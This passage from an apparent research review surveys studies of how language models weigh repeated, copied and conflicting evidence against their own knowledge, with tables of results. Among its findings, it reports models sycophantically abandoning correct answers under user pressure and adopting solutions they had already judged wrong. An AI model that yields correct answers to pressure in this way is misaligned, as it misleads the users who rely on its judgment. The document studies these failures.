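| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

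The checklist helped all six models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, widening the gap in trust between them from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produces blanket scepticism, because every model that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since the loss of trust in valid statistics was considerable in the two larger Claude models but very small in GPT-5.4. With the checklist, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 gave the analyst more influence whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

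The statistical reviews suggest why sound evidence lost weight. When asked to look for problems, the models criticised something in every valid message, so an instruction to penalise problems will also penalise valid statistics. The checklist also applied unevenly to the four sources, because the model could check only the analyst's statistics. The partner, the bank and the customer gave figures with no margin of error or p-value.

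## Repetition, copies and independent confirmation

In the workplace chats that Pradhan and Goley used, three sources gave similar figures and the analyst disagreed with all of them. The senior partner may have taken the figure from the bank, in which case only two independent sources oppose the analyst, and a reader who sides with the three because of their number would be counting the bank's figure twice.

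Suppose a model reads the date 1962 several times while looking into when the museum opened. The repetition could have any of four causes:

- **A repeated sentence.** The newspaper article gives 1962 in its headline and again in its last paragraph. The second mention adds nothing.
- **A copied report.** Another website reprints the article. This helps to confirm that the newspaper published it, but adds nothing about the date unless someone checked the date before reprinting.
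- **Several reports from one partly informative source.** Three students each ask the museum's curator and write down the answer. The second and third notes add something, because they guard against a slip by the first student, but all three depend on the curator's memory.
- **Independent confirmation.** The town's building register, compiled from its own records, also gives 1962. This report deserves its full weight.

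### What further reports from one source are worth

The students' notes are the hardest case to weigh, because the right answer lies between counting them once and counting them three times. To simplify the calculation, suppose either the town or a private donor founded the museum, with equal probability. The curator's belief is right 75% of the time, and each student independently writes down the opposite of what the curator believes 20% of the time. A single note is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%.

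If all three notes name the town, the likelihood ratio compares two probabilities:

- if the town did found the museum: 0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³ = 0.386
- if the donor did: 0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.134

The ratio is about 2.9, which raises the probability from 50% to 74%. Three independent reports with the same 65% reliability would raise it to 86%, and one report with two exact copies would raise it to 65%. On the log-odds scale, the three notes are worth 1.7 independent reports. Even a hundred more notes naming the town could not raise the probability above 75%, because they would only be further evidence of what the curator believes.

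Shao and colleagues built their test problems on this pattern. They describe the dependence between two reports by the correlation of their correctness. At 0 the reports are independent, and at 1 they are always right or wrong together. The students' notes have a correlation of about 0.3. These are the exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable:

| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | A prior of 50% becomes |
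|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65% |

The first row shows that notes from a shared source do not always share errors. If the curator were never wrong and only the students made mistakes, the three notes would count as three independent pieces of evidence. When two notes name the town and one names the donor, together they support the town exactly as much as a single note naming it would, at every correlation below 1.

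Numerical estimates need a different discount, even at the same correlation. Shao and colleagues take from Clemen and Winkler (1985) the result that k estimates with normally distributed errors and correlation ρ between those errors are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For three estimates with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 1.88 instead of 1.70.

### Three human errors, and which experiments suit a model

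People make errors with each kind of repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students rated these higher than the others, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues cite work by Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source.

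The other two errors concern where reports come from. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) describe an illusion of consensus, in which people fail to distinguish several sources that agree from several reports that go back to one source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) study correlation neglect, which is treating reports that share information as if they were independent. Someone who took the students' notes as three separate confirmations and arrived at 86% would be making this mistake.

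Experiments on the last two errors can be adapted to models fairly directly, because they test how a reader combines reports, and the experimenter can change the reports' origins while keeping their content the same. The illusory truth experiment needs more adaptation. Hasher's students had two weeks to forget where they had come across a statement, whereas a model can still read every earlier appearance in its context. A higher truth rating could also reflect the mere exposure effect, people's general tendency to rate familiar things more favourably, rather than a judgement about truth.

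*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tests whether repetition raises a model's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which would mean the effect is specific to truth. The model plays a social media user and reads five feeds of four posts each, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rates that post's claim and three new claims on a seven-point scale for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The researchers tested four small models with 100 statements, and the table gives the average difference in ratings between repeated and new claims.

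| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Each model showed a different pattern. Gemma-3-4B showed an illusory truth effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed something closer to a mere-exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated claims as slightly truer but less important, less positive and less interesting. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable change in truth ratings and rated repeated claims as less interesting. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, showed a clean illusory truth effect in a 2023 study by Griffin and colleagues, so the effect can differ even between models from the same company.

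The ratings other than truth help to identify the cause, but the effect on truth is a problem whatever the cause. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B both rated repeated claims a full point truer, so a user who relies on either model's judgment is misled equally. The experiment compares five appearances with none. A single post is already weak evidence for its claim, so part of the increase may be a reasonable response to the first appearance. Comparing five appearances with one would isolate the effect of repetition. The model also comments on posts or reshares them as it reads, and its own earlier replies are still in its context when it gives the ratings.

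### Counting documents instead of sources

Schuster and colleagues did compare repeated appearances with a single one. In their conflicts between invented sources, most models had sided with a government agency over a social media user. The researchers then gave the social media side more support in three ways. They showed the user's table twice under the same name, showed two identical tables from two different users, or showed one table with both users named in its heading. Averaged over the 13 models, the preference moved by these amounts:

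| Support for the social media claim | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users, a table each | 34 points |
| Two users named on one table | 6 points |

The models responded much more to a repeated table than to an additional source. A model that counted sources would not change its answer when one user's table appeared twice, and would respond equally to two users whether or not they shared a table. Showing the table again moved the models by 30 points, and attributing the second copy to a new user added only 4 more. Adding a second user without a second table moved them by 6. All 13 models sided with the social media claim when its table appeared twice, under one name or two, but kept their preference for the government when two users shared a single table. If a model starts at 50%, a 30-point move is what an independent source that is right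 80% of the time would justify.

Repetition had a larger effect when neither claim had a source, so source names still had some influence. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let repetition influence their choice. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking of sources.

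Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, show that the number of documents affects a model's answer even when nothing in the text repeats. They showed a model four 40-word passages from one document, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. They also merged passages from four separate documents into one record. The questions came from two collections, one of debatable claims with human-written arguments and one of contentious questions with web pages. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of the answer that the passages support, with a slash separating the two collections.

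| Model | Adding three passages to a one-passage record | Splitting one document into four records | Merging four documents into one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.0 / +14.3 | +26.4 / +25.2 | −25.2 / −24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +29.8 / +15.4 | +20.6 / +24.4 | −31.8 / −31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | +5.0 / +2.9 | +14.5 / +10.3 | −9.1 / −10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +18.9 / +18.5 | +32.7 / +25.2 | −31.2 / −26.7 |

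In seven of the eight comparisons, splitting the text into four records had a larger effect than giving the model four times as much text. The extra headings and separators cannot explain this. In a control test, Liu and colleagues gave every prompt six numbered records and the same total length, and put the passages in either one record or four. Spreading the passages across four records increased their influence in all 16 comparisons.

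The models may have responded this way because separate records usually come from separate documents, so four records would reasonably suggest four sources. If so, the error begins with the software that divided the document. Search tools routinely split long pages before passing them to a model, so a long page can count for more than a short one with better evidence.

### Copies in the news

Copying is common in the material that models read. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* examined a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and so missed many of the matching copies. The researchers classified 150 of the matching pairs with help from an AI assistant. Of these, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers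 with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced the same press release. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages.

The study then tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. It gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with supporting reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no prior knowledge of these people and accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates, so accepting a false claim is not in itself an error. The study measured whether the acceptance rate changed when copies replaced a single report. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted.

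| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

Three reprints had a large effect on the two smaller models, and the note did not significantly reduce it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could increase its acceptance only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted slightly more claims after three copies than after one report, but the difference could be due to chance. It did respond to wording, accepting every claim that three outlets reported in different words. Different wording can be a sign of separate reporting, but a language model can now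 reword an article in seconds.

The outlets' names also mattered. Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets and not to the repeated text. Yet it was among the 13 models that sided with a social media user's repeated table. The first task was to judge whether a single claim was true, and the second was to choose between two conflicting values. A model's response to repetition in one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its response in another.

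Acceptance fell back to 44% in Llama 3.2 3B and 50% in phi4 when the number of copies from different outlets rose to ten, possibly because so much identical text looks suspicious. Phi4 also gave no verdict on some of the longer prompts, and the study counted these cases as not accepting the claim.

The study describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as following the note most consistently, but the model overreacted to it. Three copies of one source should count as much as one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report, but none after three copies with the note. When a table listed the same wire story as the origin of each report, with no instruction, it accepted 1%. The model may have treated copying as a sign that the claim was false, when it was only a reason not to count the claim three times.

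Someone also has to detect the copying before they can write such a note. The study's detector, which looks for shared runs of words, found 92% of reprints that had gone through ordinary editing but none of 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. A second test checks how many of the people, places and organisations named in a report are missing from an earlier one. It separated these rewrites almost perfectly from independent reports of the same event, but it recognised only 17% of naturally occurring reports that derived from a shared source.

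### Recognising a shared origin and using it

Medical research has cases where papers are recorded as coming from the same study. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of subgroups or longer-term results. The papers have different titles, authors and findings, but they describe the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies.

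One case concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The model first reads the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial called ARISE. In a recognition task, the model sees both additions and identifies which one is independent of the first report. In a separate conversation, it receives only one addition, assesses the combined evidence for the drug, and marks whether the addition provides independent corroboration.

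GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all 30 recognition attempts, ten for each of three drugs. But when it assessed the evidence, it wrongly marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It consistently recognised that exact repeats added nothing. Qwen3-4B also passed the recognition task for all three drugs, but it marked the later paper as independent corroboration in the two cases where its assessments were in a usable format. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B did not pass the recognition task for any drug.

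This resembles the gap that Zhang and colleagues found with track records, where a model could identify the better source and still not use that information. The recognition task is easier in one respect, because it presents two papers side by side and states that one is independent, so the model only has to choose. In the assessment, the model has to think of checking for independence without being prompted. The mark is also only yes or no, so it does not measure how much the second paper changed the model's confidence in the drug. The result comes from only three drugs.

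Krishna and colleagues then told the models to combine evidence by trial and supplied the trial identifiers. On two new medical topics, GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the same-trial paper in four of five attempts without this instruction and in none with it. It still credited the independent trial every time. The instruction made no difference to Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B, which still made the error in every attempt. GPT-5.5 could therefore account for the shared origin but needed a prompt to do so, while the two smaller models seem unable to apply the rule even when given it.

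### Why "count each source once" can make answers worse

An instruction to count each source once is the right remedy only when later reports from a source add no information, and the notes from the curator's students do add some.

Shao and colleagues measured the resulting error on their problems with two sources and three reports from each. They asked each model for a probability, first without advice and then with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The typical error in the next table is the root-mean-square distance from the exact posterior, in percentage points. The weight is the number of independent reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, treated three agreeing reports as equivalent to.

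| Correlation | Correct weight | Weight in Haiku 5.5 | Haiku's error, no instruction | Haiku's error, with instruction | Opus 5.5's error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 18 | 3 | 0 |

Without the instruction to count only one report from each source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error at any correlation. When given the instruction, both followed it perfectly, so their answers had all the error it causes. For example, if all six reports agree, their errors are unrelated and the prior is 50%, the correct probability is 98%. The models would have given that answer without the instruction, but following it gives 78%.

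Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every correlation. At a correlation of 1, the instruction nearly eliminated this error. At a correlation of 0, the same instruction made the model less accurate, because discarding four of the six reports was a larger mistake than the model's own overcounting. If a model follows the rule faithfully, the instruction helps only when the model's own error is larger than the rule's.

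The two open models in the study also overcounted. When a source's reports were always right or wrong together, Qwen2.5-32B weighted three of them as 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma-3-27B weighted them as 5.5.

GPT-6 Luna, another small commercial model, instead leaned toward the stated prior and often repeated it. At a correlation of 0, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 to 25 points, although the model hardly ever followed the rule. It matched the rule's answer in 165 of 744 problems, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was also the prior. The instruction seems to have helped by moving the model away from the prior. Obedience was a poor guide to whether the instruction improved accuracy, since Opus 5.5 obeyed it and became less accurate.

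Some of the error comes from using each source's earliest report. If a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is the odd one out a third of the time, and the rule then counts the source for the wrong answer. Taking the majority of each source's reports avoids this. Shao and colleagues calculate that a model following the majority rule exactly would have a typical error of 14 points instead of 21 at a correlation of 0, although they did not give this rule to the models.

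A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models but helped little. At a correlation of 1, it reduced Haiku's typical error only from 18 to 17 points, while the strict instruction reduced it to 3.

*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how models count restated evidence when several AI agents report to one another. Shao and colleagues cite its finding that statements about sources can also weaken evidence from distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For a model at 50%, that is 1 to 3 percentage points. The reduction is small, but this evidence should have kept its full weight. The instruction in the medical study might have a similar effect. A later analysis of the same trial can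 contain new findings, and a yes-or-no mark for independence cannot show whether GPT-5.5 began to neglect them.

Removing copies before the model reads them avoids relying on the model to follow an instruction. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tried this in a simulated news stream by showing the four models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims spread through copying that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. Like the rule, this method discards anything new in a later version, and copies that the detector misses still reach the model.

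The near-perfect answers from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also required exact figures. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports only in words. Opus 5.5 then came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact posterior in 319 problems, down from all 998. It still gave sensible weights, treating three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 as worth 1.86 independent ones when the correct value was 1.70. Real documents rarely describe how they depend on one another, even in words.

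Shao and colleagues therefore suggest testing any such instruction with the model and prompt it will be used with. The tester asks the model for the probability of each claim in a set whose truth is already known, with and without the instruction. The better version is the one with the smaller average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). This comparison works even when nobody can calculate the exact posterior.

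## The model's own knowledge against outside evidence

A model's prior knowledge is one more source to weigh. Its reliability is the share of similar questions that the model answers correctly without any evidence. If a model gets 60% of questions about small-town museums right from memory, and its errors favour no particular wrong year, its memory deserves as much weight as a newspaper that is right 60% of the time. A model also assigns each answer a probability, so its memory can count for more on some questions than on others, but this helps only if the probabilities are calibrated.

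A model's own knowledge also comes from sources. If the model learned the date 1962 from the local newspaper during training, finding the same article in a search adds no new evidence. Users can rarely trace where a model learned a fact, so a document that agrees with the model's memory may be weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Measuring prior knowledge

The usual method is to ask a question without evidence, then ask it again in a new conversation with a document that gives a different answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, changing the answer in each document by small or large amounts. It measured how often a model replaced its right answer with the document's wrong one, and how often it kept a wrong answer when the document was right. When the model's original answer was right and the document was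 wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus, another model of that period, 31%.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the change in all the answer probabilities at once:

persuasion score = Σ p(answer with context) × log[p(answer with context) / p(answer without context)]

If an article shifts the model's probabilities for the museum date from 25% on each year to 70% on 1962 and 10% on each of the others, it scores 0.45. Averaging the score over many contexts gives the question's susceptibility, which was lower for familiar subjects in the model studied most closely. The score measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction, so an article that gave 1962 but moved the model toward 1958 by the same amount would also score 0.45. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du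 and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a measure of movement toward a chosen target.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than a fact's popularity does. Models should be easier to persuade about facts that change over time, since those are the facts on which a recent document is most likely to be right and the model's memory out of date.

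Results also depend on how the experimenter writes the conflicting document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. The first, from 2021, swapped one name for another in an existing passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. The later one used fluent passages that supported the false answer, and models followed the document 96% of the time.

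To measure what a model already knows, researchers have to question it without showing it the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks models for their own answer while the document is visible, and acknowledges that this does not measure what they would have said without it. Token probabilities measure a model's prior knowledge better than its stated confidence does. Kumaran tested how well each separated right answers from wrong ones in four models answering without reasoning, where guessing would score 0.5. Calibrated token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68.

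### Why a resistant model is not always better

A test that contains only false documents gives a perfect score to a model that ignores every document. The same model would fail whenever its memory was wrong and the document was right, so a test also needs cases of that kind.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran two tests on four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

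| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% |

Qwen3-8B is the best of the four models at resisting pressure and the worst at using evidence. But it gives up right answers 57 points less often than Llama-3.2-3B and corrects wrong ones only 10 points less often, so a model can be much better at resisting pressure while being only modestly worse at using evidence.

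### How evidence reshapes the answer distribution

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve open models weigh their own knowledge against outside evidence, using more than ten million trials. The main test in arithmetic used nine of the models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers first measured the probability that a model gave to each possible answer to a problem. They then told the model that a tool or a user had produced a particular answer, and measured the probabilities again.

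They describe the change with two quantities, a prior weight w and a shift caused by the evidence. For the suggested answer against the right one:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + shift

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, because the evidence should be added to what the model already believed without diluting it. In all nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose a model considers 127 twenty times as probable as 137, and a calculator then reports 137. If that report is ten times as probable when the answer is 137 as when it is 127, the model should still prefer 127 by 2 to 1. But if the model weights the calculator's report correctly and gives its own prior a weight of 0.4, the initial odds of 20 shrink to 20^0.4, or 3.3, and it wrongly prefers 137 by 3 to 1.

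A prior weight below 1 is an error only if the model's initial probabilities are reliable, and in this test they may not be. When a model had a typical wrong answer to a problem, it initially gave that answer a higher probability than the right one in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Discounting such a poor first guess somewhat could improve the final answer. The effect of the source label is harder to justify. The prior weight was 0.30 to 0.85 when the suggestion came from a user and 0.00 to 0.44 when the same number came from a tool. A tool may well be more reliable than a user, but that should affect only the shift, not the prior weight.

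The discount applies to the model's belief just before a message arrives, including the effect of earlier messages. If w is 0.4, two messages leave the original belief with a weight of 0.16 and the first message with a weight of 0.4. In the two-message tests, later messages did count for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. The equation is only approximate for other answers, because showing a model one number also raised the probabilities of other wrong numbers.

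A suggestion adds to what a model already believes, so models are most easily misled by errors they would have made themselves. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer to a problem 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. For the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 99% and about 65%. A tool whose mistakes match the model's can therefore do much more damage than another tool with the same error rate. A test that replaces a tool's output with random errors will underestimate this risk.

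### When the same advice helps and harms

Kawada and Kellis then compared problems by how often a model solved them unaided. On problems the models almost never solved alone, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it showed roughly where the answer lay. On problems they solved 76% of the time alone, the same kind of wrong answer reduced their success rate to 22%. Even on problems they always solved alone, it reduced the rate to 41%.

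This is why a rule based only on the source's reliability cannot be best. Whether to consult a source depends on three success rates: the model's accuracy alone (G), its accuracy after a right suggestion (P₊) and its accuracy after a wrong one (P₋). If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the source is r × P₊ + (1 − r) × P₋. Consulting it helps when this is greater than G, which means that r must exceed a threshold:

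threshold = (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

The table works through two invented problems, with a source that is right 60% of the time.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 10% | 76% |
| Accuracy after a right suggestion | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 15% | 22% |
| Accuracy with the 60% source | 60% | 66% |
| Threshold | below 0% | 74% |

Consulting the source raises accuracy by 50 points on the hard problem and lowers it by 10 on the easy one. A rule based only on the source's accuracy, which is 60% on both problems, must treat them the same way, so it loses accuracy on the easy problem if it consults the source and on the hard one if it doesn't. The best rule consults the source only on the hard problem, which requires knowing how accurate the model is on each.

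The next table gives the thresholds measured on problems that each model solved unaided between 10% and 90% of the time. The wrong suggestions were all close to the right answer. A threshold below 0% means that even a wrong suggestion raised accuracy, and one above 100% means that even a right suggestion lowered it.

| Model | Prior weight, user | Prior weight, tool | A wrong suggestion harms above this unaided accuracy | Lowest and highest thresholds |
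|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 27% | −34% to 134% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | no single point | −23% to 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 36% | −33% to 99% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 45% | −133% to 133% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 45% | −68% to 148% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 16% | −3% to 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 19% | −9% to 108% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 47% | −52% to 68% |
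| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 47% | −99% to 95% |

In all nine models, the thresholds range from below 0% to at least 68%, so a source that is right 60% of the time helps each model on some problems and harms it on others.

A simple rule can still be nearly as accurate as the best one. For a source that is right 80% of the time, always consulting it was at most 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the best rule, while never consulting it was 18 to 35 points less accurate. If a single policy is needed for a good source, letting the model use it is the better choice.

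The result is also consistent with the Bayesian account, in which the prior helps determine whether a report changes the answer. A reader with accurate probabilities who knew each source's reliability could safely consult every source, because a weak report would not change a well-supported answer. The models lost accuracy because they did not weigh the suggestion this way. Kawada and Kellis assume that a model responds the same way whatever the source's true reliability, which is reasonable when the prompt does not state that reliability.

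A better rule needs an estimate of what the model knows about the particular question. Kawada and Kellis got one by sampling 48 unaided answers to each problem, which would take a lot of compute in everyday use. *Don't Pick a Winner* proposes combining calibrated evidence about the model's knowledge of each fact with a user-chosen setting for how far to trust the documents. Both enter as log-odds shifts, so neither automatically overrides the other.

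### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Prior knowledge includes the ability to check an answer as well as to produce one. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles that are hard to solve, but whose solutions are easy to check against a list of conditions. When asked to check wrong solutions, with room to work through them, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90%. When a user or tool supplied the same solutions and the task was to solve the puzzle, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every wrong solution, even though it had rejected all of them when asked to check.

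The models may not have checked. In similar tests on science problems, ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, although they could have used 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted wrong answers in 45% of its shortest responses but only 21% of its longest. The puzzle result therefore provides little evidence about models that reason at length by default.

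Misleading advice can also hurt a model's performance when the model can see everything it needs. Satla and Nagaraj gave models a full map with the rewards marked, so the models could plan a route themselves. Compared with no advice, misleading advice lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Knowledge, user and document together

A model often has to weigh its own knowledge against a user and a document at the same time. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and mathematics. Each question had thirteen versions. One contained no claims, four contained a single right or wrong claim from a user or a document, and eight contained a claim from each, in every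 combination of right and wrong and in both orders.

The researchers estimated how much each source multiplied the odds of a right answer. The figure for the model's own knowledge compares questions it got right unaided with those it got wrong. The figures for the user and the document compare a right claim with no claim. These are some of the results for the common-sense questions:

| Model | Own knowledge | User | Document |
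|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 12 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B, after instruction training | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 17 | 11 | 22 |

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The user's factor ranged from 0.43 times the document's in Qwen3-4B with reasoning to 1.55 times in Llama 3.1 70B, both on the common-sense questions. The average ratio was 0.9, a difference of only about 0.1 in log-odds. This difference nearly disappeared when the claims were worded more naturally to fit the question. The preference for documents is therefore common but usually weak, and we can infer little from it about any particular model.

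Li, Chu and colleagues also asked whether models can tell helpful claims from harmful ones. On average, the models replaced their own wrong answer with a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the source and the question set, but kept a correct answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. The researchers call a model "impressionable" if it usually accepts correct claims but keeps fewer than half of its correct answers when given wrong ones, and 67% to 96% of the models met this definition.

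The claims came without reasons, so a model could judge them only by what it already knew. This knowledge gave some protection, since models gave up right answers less often than they corrected wrong ones. As in the arithmetic tests, whether an impressionable model does well depends on what it knows. One example is a model that adopts 90% of right claims when it is wrong and keeps 31% of its right answers when a claim is wrong. If a right claim never makes it abandon a right answer, and a wrong claim never leads it to one, a model that is right 80% of the time alone benefits from documents that are right more than 75% of the time. If the model is right only 50% of the time alone, it benefits from documents that are right more than 43% of the time.

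Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, kept 57% of its right answers when told to answer only from its own knowledge, up from 45% without that instruction. It was no less willing to accept right claims, which is surprising because a model that followed the instruction literally would accept no claims at all.

### Holding on to a first answer and yielding to criticism

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on city latitudes, showing Gemma 3 12B its own first answer made it more confident and less likely to change that answer. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, it changed in 85% of trials with the answer hidden and 39% with it visible.

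To test whether the model gives more weight to anything in the prompt than to its memory, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible. The effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from another model, with changes in 33% of trials when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The model therefore seems to favor its own answer specifically. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

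Yet the same model overreacts to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden and an adviser that was right 50% of the time disagreed, the model usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%, although that adviser was only guessing and should not have changed any answer. The threshold rose to 92% for an adviser that was right 60% of the time and to 96% for one that was right 70% of the time.

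These two errors can cancel out. After opposing advice, the model's confidence was far too low when its first answer was hidden, but 9 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. An experimenter who looked only at ordinary conversations, where the first answer is always visible, might conclude that the model handles criticism fairly well. Hiding the first answer would reveal the overreaction.

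Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the model too deferential. But a model that simply deferred to others would also give too much weight to advice that agrees with its own answer, and this model gave such advice almost exactly the right weight.

How often models keep an outdated answer varies greatly by model and task. *DERELAB* (2026) measures this by giving models new information that changes the correct conclusion. On problems with rules that allow exceptions, Qwen3-32B kept its original conclusion in 48% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 43% and GPT-5-mini in 2%. On problems about inherited properties, GPT-5.1 kept its original conclusion in 5% of cases and Gemma-4-E4B in 64%.

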